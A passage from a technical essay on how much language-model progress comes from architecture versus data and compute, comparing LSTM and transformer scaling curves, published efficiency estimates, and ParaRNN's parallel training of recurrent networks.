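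The factor of 3.7 comes from the training recipe. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most extra compute into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is compute. The later Chinchilla recipe grows both at about the same rate. The two recipes nearly agree around 10²⁰ FLOP, where the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix gives a gain of 1.2 from switching to the Chinchilla recipe. The gain rises to 3.7 at the 2023 budget and about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP. So a gain can grow with scale even when the architecture stays the same, although it isn't clear how many developers followed the older advice.

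The 352-fold figure compares an LSTM that gets the better split with a transformer that gets the older, worse one. If both get the better split, the transformer's advantage is 352 × 3.7, or about 1,300-fold. This figure is more relevant to the value of architecture alone, since someone scaling up an LSTM today would be unlikely to use the old split.

### What an LSTM would have to spend

The fitted curves make it possible to estimate what an LSTM would need to match a given transformer. For a modern transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, the excess loss is

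86.2 × (10²²)^(−0.093) ≈ 0.78

The LSTM's curve is 39.7 · C^(−0.067). It reaches the same excess when

C = (39.7/0.78)^(1/0.067) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The LSTM would therefore need roughly 3,000 times the transformer's compute. Putting 10²² into f(C) directly gives only about 340, but that ratio applies when the LSTM is the model trained with 10²² FLOP, which a transformer can match with 3 × 10¹⁹.

The same calculation for a transformer trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP gives about 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP for the LSTM, or about 62,000 times as much. Both results are long extrapolations. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train by the rule C ≈ 6ND, so the first example is almost five orders of magnitude beyond it and the second is eight.

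The calculation raises a ratio to the power 1/0.067, or nearly 15, so a small error in the exponent produces an enormous error in the result. The table shows what happens if the gap between the two exponents, 0.026, is 25% smaller or larger. Both cases use the same LSTM loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, where there are measurements, and change only the slope above that point.

| Transformer's compute | LSTM's compute with the fitted gap | With a gap 25% smaller | With a gap 25% larger |
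|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ (3,200 times) | 5 × 10²⁴ (470 times) | 3 × 10²⁶ (34,000 times) |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10³⁰ (62,000 times) | 7 × 10²⁸ (3,500 times) | 4 × 10³¹ (2 million times) |

Gundlach and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own total and got a range of 485 to 35,860 around their central estimate of 3,360. When they changed the exponent without holding the curve to any measured point, the range widened to between 17 and 2.16 million. This wider range is less informative because the altered curves no longer fit the experiments.

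The estimate also depends on which transformer the LSTM is compared with. With the retro transformer's constants, the LSTM would need about 1,300 times the compute in the first example and 16,000 times in the second. The two transformers' exponents differ by 0.004, which is negligible at the sizes the researchers trained but amounts to a factor of four over eight orders of magnitude.

Despite this uncertainty, the LSTM needs at least hundreds of times the transformer's compute in every entry in the table. Whether a training run could be that large depends on which transformer the LSTM has to match. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a policy proposal, *AI 2040*, that takes 10²⁶ FLOP as the size of today's training runs and would let them grow to 10³² by 2035. On the central estimate, an LSTM could match the 10²² FLOP transformer with a training run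 of today's size. Matching the larger transformer would take about 12,000 times as much compute as today's runs, which is still within the limit proposed for 2035.

Training text might be a tighter limit than compute. If the LSTM kept the 40 tokens per parameter used in the experiments, a run of 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, roughly 2,000 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Nobody knows the best ratio for an LSTM of that size, but a design that wastes compute will usually need more text as well.

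### Progress relative to what

Because the gain grows with compute, estimates of how fast algorithms improve depend on which older architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but relative to ordinary "dense" transformers, which use all their parameters on every token, it stays at a factor of 2.

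Both figures describe the same models. The 63% comes from growth in compute, since notable models have used about 4.1 times more each year. On the fitted curves, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as roughly the 0.33 to 0.39 power of the transformer's compute, or 59% to 73% a year. The gain therefore keeps growing with compute even if nobody invents anything new. A forecaster who measures progress from an old baseline and then assumes that current models will improve at the same rate is counting the invention of the transformer as new progress every year.

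Forethought used the higher figures from the paper's first version to show how much the measured historical gain depends on the compute budget. At the budgets developers actually had, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain still came from the transformer. In its summary of the first version, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the paper, attributed 91% of the gains at a 2025 budget of 2 × 10²³ FLOP to the two changes that depend on scale.

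The estimate of zero growth against dense transformers is less certain than the general point because it assumes that mixture-of-experts is worth a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain is larger and grows with compute. One found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but if the studies are right that the gain grows with compute, transformers have become more scalable since 2017, and the LSTM has fallen further behind than these calculations show.

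Another attempt to measure progress, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts models on one scale of capability and assumes that better algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every compute budget. The paper notes in an appendix that if better algorithms instead change how quickly capability rises with compute, the gain could be much greater at large budgets. Testing this would require frontier models trained at very different scales, so the paper leaves it for future work.

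The modest gains at small scale may also partly reflect what researchers were trying to do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large budgets, but suggests that this happened because researchers were scaling up and so looked for methods that would make use of more compute. Under a long-term limit on compute, they might get better at small training runs. The LSTM's fairly respectable results at small scale therefore aren't evidence that small networks have little left to gain, though this doesn't make the LSTM any more competitive at large scale.

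### Does architecture change the exponent?

The large numbers all depend on a difference between two exponents, and researchers have disagreed for years about whether architecture changes exponents. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues found that it did not. They trained networks on increasingly large portions of their datasets for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Error fell as a power law in every field, and better models moved the curve down without making it steeper. If that held in general, the LSTM's disadvantage would be a constant factor that fairly little extra compute could overcome.

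But their exponents describe how error falls with more data, not more compute, and they studied only six models across the four fields. One architecture could learn as fast as another from each added example but gain less from each added operation. So the study doesn't directly contradict Gundlach and colleagues, although the 2017 paper's title shows how regular these curves looked before anybody had compared very different designs over a wide range.

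The 2020 scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues contains evidence both for and against the importance of architecture. Changing a transformer's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected the loss, as long as the number of parameters stayed the same. But LSTMs trained on the same text, with 1,024 tokens of context, matched transformers only on tokens near the start of the context. They fell behind on later tokens, roughly as one would expect from the LSTM's step-by-step memory.

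Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found the clearest early evidence that architecture affects how quickly loss falls with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of speech from 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. Excess loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the transformer, so halving it took about 63 times the compute for the LSTM and about 34 times for the transformer. The LSTM was better at small sizes, but its lead shrank as the models grew.

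With those exponents, the formula for f gives a gain that grows as C^0.15, compared with C^0.28 in the text experiments. Ten times the compute would raise the gain by a factor of 1.4 in speech and 1.9 in text. The transformer has the steeper curve in both studies, which is some evidence that the pattern is general because the data were so different, but how much steeper it is differs between them.

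*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including several transformer variants, a type of convolutional network and one built from multilayer perceptrons. It found that architecture affects scaling and that the best performer can change with size. A ranking from small experiments is therefore a poor guide to which old design would do best with a very large amount of compute.

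Against this background, the direction of the result from Gundlach and colleagues looks plausible, but its size looks uncertain. Their models were small, and they had little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to guide them. They point out that the field took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that the right settings might give the LSTM a better scaling curve. Something similar has happened with optimizers. Researchers long thought that plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for transformers, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap.

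Some details of the set-up probably hurt the LSTM. The training signal passed back through only 32 tokens at a time, so training did little to directly teach the network longer connections. The LSTM also had just one layer at every size. Two layers did worse in the researchers' tests, but those tests stopped at about 20 million parameters, and one layer is unlikely to still be the best choice with billions. The baseline also leaves out later LSTM variants, some of which researchers have trained with 7 billion parameters.

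The short text segments, by contrast, favored the LSTM. The models were given 128 tokens at a time, and Kaplan and colleagues found LSTMs competitive only on tokens near the start of a text. The LSTM's disadvantage could well be greater on long documents or large computer programs, which people now expect language models to handle. It isn't obvious which of these effects is larger.

Scaling exponents from separate experiments are hard to compare, because they depend on the data and tokenizer as well as the architecture. Gundlach and colleagues got 0.093 for their modern transformer. Another group using the same tokenizer on slightly different data got 0.092 to 0.106, and the Chinchilla researchers got 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. These differences can be larger than the 0.026 between the LSTM and the transformer, so a meaningful comparison has to test both architectures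 in the same experiment. A well-tuned experiment of this kind that runs to perhaps 10²¹ FLOP is still missing.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of current language models fix their exponents. For example, they attribute the effect of depth to many layers averaging out one another's errors. On this view, changes in data or detailed design can lower the constant a, but only a different class of model would have a better exponent. This view is compatible with a worse exponent for the LSTM and with the small difference between the retro and modern transformers.

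*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to the transformer can improve its scaling exponent. The changes aim to give the network more usable depth for the same compute. One model with 7.4 billion parameters matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute, and the advantage grew with scale. If this holds at larger compute budgets, the 2017 transformer could end up like the LSTM, able to reach the same results as its successors but needing a growing multiple of their compute as the target performance rises.

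None of this shows whether an LSTM could reach general intelligence with unlimited compute, because that depends on the loss floor. Droppo and Elibol found the same floor for both architectures in speech, and took this as a hint that the floor depends on the data rather than the network. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floor separately for their LSTM and both transformers and got about 1.9 each time. This is mildly encouraging for the LSTM, but the losses they compared were at least 2.5 above the floor, so they could easily have missed a somewhat higher floor for the LSTM, especially one that appears only in texts longer than 128 tokens.

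## Whether small improvements drive progress

The transformer replaced the LSTM around 2017. Language models have improved enormously since then, though only parts of their architecture have changed. If those changes produced most of the improvement, an old design left unchanged would soon fall behind, but the early transformer may already have been good enough if the improvement came mostly from better text and bigger training budgets.

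In those years, researchers adjusted the architecture and the training recipe, and they collected and filtered better text. At the same time, engineers fitted the programs to particular chips so the same arithmetic ran faster. Laboratories also added new stages after training on text, above all reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Published rates of "algorithmic progress" include these kinds of work in different proportions, which explains much of the disagreement about the rates.

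### Old recipes and new text

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, reported an experiment that separates the effect of the model from the effect of the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one openly published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public collection of text, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. A model recipe includes both the architecture and the training method, so optimizers and learning-rate schedules changed along with activation functions and the encoding of word order. Every model was a transformer. They trained combinations of recipe and text at five budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and searched for the best model size each time.

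Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different text, because a model does best on text like its training data. Patel and Han therefore used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, and calculated how much less compute each newer model recipe or training corpus needed to reach a given score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These are compute efficiency gains of 51% a year from data and 24% a year from model recipes.

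They also trained all 49 pairings at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding a fixed effect for the recipe to a fixed effect for the text explained 88% of the variance in scores, so a new recipe helped about as much on old text as on new. The savings in compute don't multiply, though. The product of 12.0 and 3.7 is 44, but the joint gain was 57% a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. (Effects that add up in scores multiply in compute only if scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and equally fast for every pairing.)

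The data figure mostly reflects data quality. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so runs this small don't benefit from the much larger size of newer collections.

If the factor of 3.7 held at every scale, a laboratory could match the 2025 recipe by training a model with the GPT-2 recipe on today's text, using 3.7 times as much compute. The compute used to train notable models has grown by about that factor every year.

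Patel and Han warn against this reading. They think model research mattered mainly because it made larger runs workable. As networks grow, gradients explode or vanish, chips run out of memory, and training becomes too slow to finish. Many changes since 2019 removed such obstacles, including new placements of the normalization step, mixture-of-experts, and FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention on graphics chips. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP captures almost none of this benefit, though even at that scale, Patel and Han's version of the GPT-3 recipe had gradient spikes on one of the collections. But OpenAI trained GPT-3 itself with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the old recipe stays workable over a good part of the range.

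Small tests can also miss an ordinary gain in efficiency. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) studies Canon layers, small additions to the transformer that apply short convolutions to neighbouring tokens. In an earlier test with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, most differences between architectures disappeared, and the gain from Canon layers was generally smaller than the variation between random starting points. With at least ten times the tokens and better text, transformers with Canon layers did better in every matched comparison. The paper does not establish whether the extra tokens or the better text made the difference. The test that missed the gain used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 80 times Patel and Han's largest budget.

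The value of better data may shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one may be able to absorb it without much harm. Heavy filtering also leaves so little text that trainers have to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small budgets but hurt at large ones. So the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 applies to small models, and it could reverse at the frontier.

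### Adding up the changes

Steve Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, examined the same history through published results, though he says he has no experience training language models. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, changes to the core learning algorithm, such as the architecture, optimizer and tokenizer, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

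He roughly estimates a factor of 2 or 3 for mixture-of-experts, at most 1.5 for five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 for newer tricks they didn't test, such as the Muon optimizer. Together these give about 9. He leaves out the Chinchilla split between model size and data, which he treats as correcting one badly chosen setting.

An earlier version of the post estimated the gain at three- to fivefold. Byrnes raised the estimate after readers objected. One of them listed many techniques from the DeepSeek and Kimi models that nobody had included, and credited Muon alone with a factor of 2. The total therefore depends on which techniques people have measured, and a few more overlooked ones could raise it again.

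Some of the most useful changes don't fit into such a total. The original transformer could in principle process very long texts, but its memory demands would have left the chips almost idle. A 2019 change called multi-query attention reduced memory use but also lowered quality somewhat, and later variants recovered most of that loss. Byrnes thinks these changes were probably very important but doesn't know how to quantify them. The older transformer's difficulty with long texts may be a worse handicap than a tenfold disadvantage in compute, since a system that does a person's job has to keep track of long documents and long stretches of its own work.

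The gains from hardware-specific optimization are easier to bound. A careless first program might run 20 times slower than a well-tuned one, and FlashAttention alone sped up some training set-ups threefold. But a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, so these gains can't keep compounding. One of Byrnes's readers collected figures for the share of their chips' theoretical speed that large training runs achieved, which range from 30% in 2019 to 55% for one run in 2024, with a 2025 run at 39%. Engineers have worked hard to keep this share roughly steady as clusters grew.

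The effects of data and algorithms can be hard to separate even after the results are known. The same reader pointed out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, but an older model needing less compute doesn't fit steady algorithmic progress or any simple trend.

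### The falling cost of matching GPT-2

Byrnes checked his account against a well-documented case. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, at about $8 per chip-hour, or $43,000 in total. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight graphics chips, for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, or by half every nine months.

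Byrnes suggests that the 600 might break down like this:

- 6 from cheaper hardware, based on Epoch AI's estimate that arithmetic per dollar improves by 30% a year;
- 5 from the core learning algorithm, his guess;
- 2.5 from optimization for the hardware, his guess;
- 8 from better data, his guess.

Of the four factors, only the hardware one has a source. Given that factor and the known costs, the other three must multiply to about 100, but many other combinations of values would fit equally well. The breakdown does show that his tenfold estimate is compatible with the case, as he intended.

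Patel and Han's later experiment gives a partial check, because it starts from the same recipe and nearly the same text. Their separate factors, 12.0 for data and 3.7 for models, are close to his 8 and 5, but their joint gain of 15 is well below his product of 40. If 15 is more accurate for nanochat, optimization or cheaper hardware must have contributed more than he supposed. The two comparisons use different benchmarks and different modern recipes, so a gap this size doesn't refute him.

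### Threefold, fourfold or tenfold a year

Other estimates are much higher. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving about every eight months, or roughly threefold a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year". Over seven years, these rates compound to roughly 2,000-fold and 16,000-fold, compared with Byrnes's tenfold.

Part of the gap with Ho and colleagues' figure comes from the baseline, because theirs includes the transformer and its growing advantage over the LSTM. They also measured loss on fixed texts. Better training data lowers that loss only slightly, so it can't easily account for the rest of the gap.

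Anson Ho, who led that study, has since reviewed the evidence in a newsletter for the research organisation Epoch AI. With updated data, the 95% interval around the threefold estimate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The interval is wide because developers seldom disclose training compute and few tests stay useful long enough to track a trend. Ho still thinks software improves more than threefold a year. His guess, which covers all stages of training and includes data, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. He says it changes from day to day.

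Ho's estimate of a tenfold gain per year implies that methods became about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He finds this odd, because the two models don't look very different as algorithms. He suggests that data quality and scale-dependent gains explain most of the increase, but he isn't sure they are enough to account for it.

For the role of data, he relies on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge argues that forecasters credit algorithms with whatever progress compute doesn't explain, when much of it comes from better text. He also sees signs that architecture and optimizers have begun to matter more than they did between 2022 and 2024, citing DeepSeek's new form of attention and Muon. Gundlach and colleagues don't settle the matter. According to a correction on a repost of Millidge's essay,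 the poster had misread what the Gundlach paper implies about data.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger "teacher" model, can inflate the figures further. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The apparent thirtyfold gain leaves out the teacher's own compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but it helps much less in reaching a new one.

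Amodei's figure is harder to interpret. He described a steady flow of "compute multipliers", mostly about 1.2, some about 2 and a few about 10. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of their speed that it can use drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. Amodei might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But the company's compute has also grown, and multiplying that growth by the 1.5-fold gain would count the same improvement twice.

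Byrnes reads Amodei as claiming at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, but that reading is probably too strong. Amodei's figure of 4-fold a year was a guess at the current rate, and he said progress had sped up from an earlier estimate of 1.68-fold a year. If the rate had climbed steadily from 1.68 to 4 over seven years, the total gain would be about 800-fold. He also said the 1.68 estimate left out efficiency and hardware, so the 4-fold figure may include gains from cheaper chips. Without the 30% a year from hardware, the current rate would be about 3-fold a year. Amodei's and Byrnes's estimates would still be far apart, and Amodei has seen results that outsiders haven't.

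| Estimate | Gain per year | Measure of performance | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, models only | 1.24 | Easy benchmark questions | Public model recipes, 2019 to 2025 |
| Byrnes, core algorithm | About 1.3 | Mixed published results | Changes since 2018, without the transformer itself |
| Patel and Han, models and data | 1.57 | Easy benchmark questions | Public model recipes and public text |
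| Ho and colleagues | About 3 | Loss on fixed texts | Pretraining methods since 2012, with the transformer |
| Amodei | About 4 | Not specified | Architecture, efficiency and perhaps hardware |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | About 10 | General capability | All training methods and data |

The low estimates also rest on public methods, and companies keep some of their best methods private. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares the smallest models that reach 15% on a benchmark. The compute needed to reach that score fell about fiftyfold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, and firm-specific methods contributed roughly as much to that reduction as progress shared by all firms.

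Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) makes a more extreme claim, that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, judged by loss on text held back from training. The reported advantage ranges from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematics. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the result, and Magic has an obvious interest in it. Developers also often train a smaller model for longer than is efficient so that it will be cheaper to run, which makes their training look wasteful in a comparison like this. If an independent test confirms even a tenfold advantage, though, either Byrnes's total is too low or data matters much more than he assumed.

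### OpenAI's loss curve

Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess how the loss of the leading companies' models had changed. That month, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the loss of 13 base models, before any later training stages, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the newest models.

Pretraining loss fell unevenly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out how little it changed in the earlier period. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4, but its base model was hardly better at prediction,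 so he concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training stages and the move to reasoning models.

That would mean small architectural changes contributed little to progress in those years. However, the curve may understate how much pretraining improved, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer after GPT-4 and the published figures may not correct for this. A tokenizer that cuts text into fewer, longer pieces usually gives a higher loss per piece, which could hide some improvement.

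OpenAI attributes the steep fall in loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI doing the research. In a reply to Cotra and Denain, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) offers a more mundane version of this explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research all at once, and caught up on compute. On that account, many modest improvements added up to a substantial one. But the curve plots loss against date, not compute, so it doesn't show how much of the drop they caused.

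### If compute stops growing

Whether small improvements could sustain progress by themselves will matter in practice if cost, regulation or a chip shortage stops training budgets from growing. Forethought compares two possibilities. In one, researchers draw on a single pool of improvements, each worth the same at any scale. Holding compute fixed would then slow progress only by limiting experiments. In the other, improvements help only above a certain scale, so each increase in compute opens a new pool. Past progress would then have been much slower without growing budgets.

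Forethought thinks the second picture fits pretraining better. In that picture, more compute also makes good ideas easier to find. Even a clumsy early transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's scale, while at small scale researchers could mistake its advantage for the result of tuning. An architecture that looks mediocre today might therefore excel with a thousand times the compute, though that applies to undiscovered designs as much as to old ones.

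This scale-dependence lowers the estimate of what researchers could achieve with fixed compute, but Forethought notes that it also makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress. Far more improvements may be available at 10³² FLOP than at 10²⁷, in which case progress could be fast even if compute stopped growing at 10³². Forethought considers scale-dependence only weak evidence about how much progress is to come. The case for scale-dependence is also much weaker for reinforcement learning on reasoning. Such training seems to need a model that already succeeds some of the time, which suggests that it depends on scale, but nobody has published a curve showing how its gains grow with compute.

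Forethought concludes that people who assume the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year underestimate how long a limit on the size of training runs would remain effective. It also concludes that attempts to slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow would probably fail, because larger runs would make the better methods obvious.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependence inflates estimates of progress but thinks the effect is small in the numbers companies use. Suppose a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it. The gain looks like 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that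 model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold. The inflation is small because compute grew only threefold between the 2025 and 2026 models.

Davidson made these numbers up, and he asks companies to publish the real ones. His correction concerns methods that researchers have already found, so it doesn't settle whether they would have found them without larger runs. Two weeks earlier, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), he allowed that progress might be much slower if new algorithms only emerge at new scales. He was commenting on an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. METR saw no bottleneck ahead, which Davidson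 counts as some evidence against a limit from scale. But Anthropic's compute wasn't fixed during that time, so the finding is only indirect evidence about what would happen if it were.

If most progress has come from better data, further progress with fixed compute depends on the supply of data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes shortages of volume, quality and coverage, where coverage means examples of skills that are missing from existing data. The improvements Patel and Han measured came mostly from selecting better parts of the same web crawl, which can raise quality but can't add examples of missing skills. A step-by-step record of how an expert builds a financial model, for example, has to come from another source, and a model with a better architecture would also need it.

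## Old architectures trained with modern compute

The most direct way to test an old architecture's potential is to train it with modern amounts of compute. Gundlach and colleagues did this with LSTMs, but their largest had about 20 million parameters, and they extrapolated the figures for bigger ones. Other researchers have trained old designs, or close relatives of them, with far more compute, first on images and more recently on text.

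### Perceptrons and convolutional networks

In 2010, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained a very large multilayer perceptron that read handwritten digits more accurately than the convolutional network that had set a record in 2003. By then, perceptrons looked outdated even for this task. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) reports an error rate of 0.35% on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with plain backpropagation and no convolution. The convolutional network's error rate was 0.40%, and that of a perceptron with one hidden layer was 0.70%. The group used graphics chips because training such a large perceptron on ordinary processors was next to impossible. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), they reduced the error rate to 0.31% by combining several perceptrons.

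On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, the perceptron made 35 mistakes and the convolutional network had made 40. That difference is too small to show that the perceptron was better, but it clearly performed about as well. It also trained on distorted copies of the training digits, from which it learned to recognize a slightly slanted 7 as a 7. A convolutional network's architecture provides some of this tolerance for distortion, though the 2003 record-holder also trained on distorted images. The perceptron had to learn all of it from examples, and graphics chips made that training fast enough to be practical.

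Faster hardware helped an even older system much less. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the convolutional network for reading digits that LeCun and colleagues had published in 1989. It had fewer than 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 images. Training time fell from three days on a workstation to about a minute and a half on a laptop, but the network still misread about 4% of the test digits. Modernizing the training recipe and activation function cut that to about 1.6%, and training on several times as much data cut it further, to about 1.25%. The 1989 network had already learned most of what it could from its few thousand images, so the extra speed mainly helped with testing improvements.

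Photographs are a harder test. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) first trained perceptrons on millions of labelled images. The best then got 95% right on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, but only 58% on a relabelled version of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. The best reached 90.4% on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers (which treat patches of an image as tokens) trained with similar compute. The perceptrons were trained with a tiny fraction of that compute, so the gap between 58% and 90.4% doesn't show how much convolution helps.

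The convolutional network is probably the best example of an old architecture keeping up with newer ones. But the convolutional networks in this test belonged to a family published in 2021, and the strongest of the 2023 perceptrons had shortcut connections around their layers, which the perceptrons of the 1980s lacked. This problem of later modifications is much more serious for the LSTM.

### Why LSTMs leave chips idle

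A transformer can process all the tokens in a training text at once, but an LSTM can't start on the thousandth token until it has the result from the 999th. Suppose the arithmetic for one step takes 0.1 microseconds and moving the result to where the next step needs it takes 2 microseconds. The chip would then spend about 5% of its time computing.

*M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains why recurrent networks are slow on graphics chips. A graphics chip divides a large matrix multiplication among many small processors, each of which produces one piece of the result. For the next step of a recurrent network, each processor needs pieces that the others have just made, so the pieces have to go out to the chip's main memory and back at every token.

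Processing many texts in parallel would use the chip more fully, but a large model leaves little memory for them. One fast method for recurrent networks processes texts in groups of 16 and pads incomplete groups, so with only four texts, it wastes three quarters of the recurrent arithmetic. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) points out that making each update deeper also slows training, because the extra delay recurs at every token in both the forward and backward passes.

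Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* uses its title to describe cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Graphics chips are good at large batches of independent multiplications, which suits perceptrons, convolution and attention. They are worse at long chains of small steps, such as those in an LSTM. With different chips, researchers might have spent the past decade improving LSTMs.

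Hardware can't be the whole explanation, though. Gundlach and colleagues compared designs by how much arithmetic they used, regardless of how long it took, and the LSTM still did worse. Hardware could have hurt the LSTM only indirectly in that comparison, because researchers got far less practice tuning a network that was slow to train. If LSTMs could train in parallel, it would be easier to tell how much of their disadvantage comes from the chips.

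### How ParaRNN removes the wait

*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), a project at Apple, introduced a way to train variants of two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), in parallel. The GRU, which dates from 2014, is a simpler relative of the LSTM. The method builds on earlier work that trained GRUs in parallel on time series.

A recurrent network computes each memory h from the previous memory and the current input x:

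hₗ = f(hₗ₋₁, xₗ)

A computer normally evaluates these formulas in order. ParaRNN treats them as a system of equations, one for each token, with the memories as the unknowns. It starts with a guess for every memory, measures how far the guesses are from satisfying the equations, and corrects them all together. It computes the corrections with Newton's method, which approximates each curved function by a straight line near the current guess.

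Take a toy network whose memory is a single number, with f(h, x) = x + ½h². (Real cells use other curves, but squaring keeps the arithmetic easy.) The memory starts at 0 and the three inputs are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Working from left to right gives:

- h₁ = 1
- h₂ = 0.5 + ½ × 1² = 1
- h₃ = 0.2 + ½ × 1² = 0.7

ParaRNN makes its first guesses by treating the memory before each token as zero. In the toy case, the guesses are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Putting them into the right-hand side of the equations gives 1, 1 and 0.325, so the guesses are too low by 0, 0.5 and 0.125.

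Raising h₂ will also raise h₃, and the slope of f says by how much. Here the slope equals the previous memory, so it is 1 for the second equation and 0.5 for the third. Each correction δ is the slope times the correction before it, plus the guess's own error:

- δ₁ = 0
- δ₂ = 1 × δ₁ + 0.5 = 0.5
- δ₃ = 0.5 × δ₂ + 0.125 = 0.375

The new guesses are 1, 1 and 0.575. A second round adds 0.125 to the last guess and doesn't change the others.

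| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After one correction | 1 | 1 | 0.575 |
| After two corrections | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

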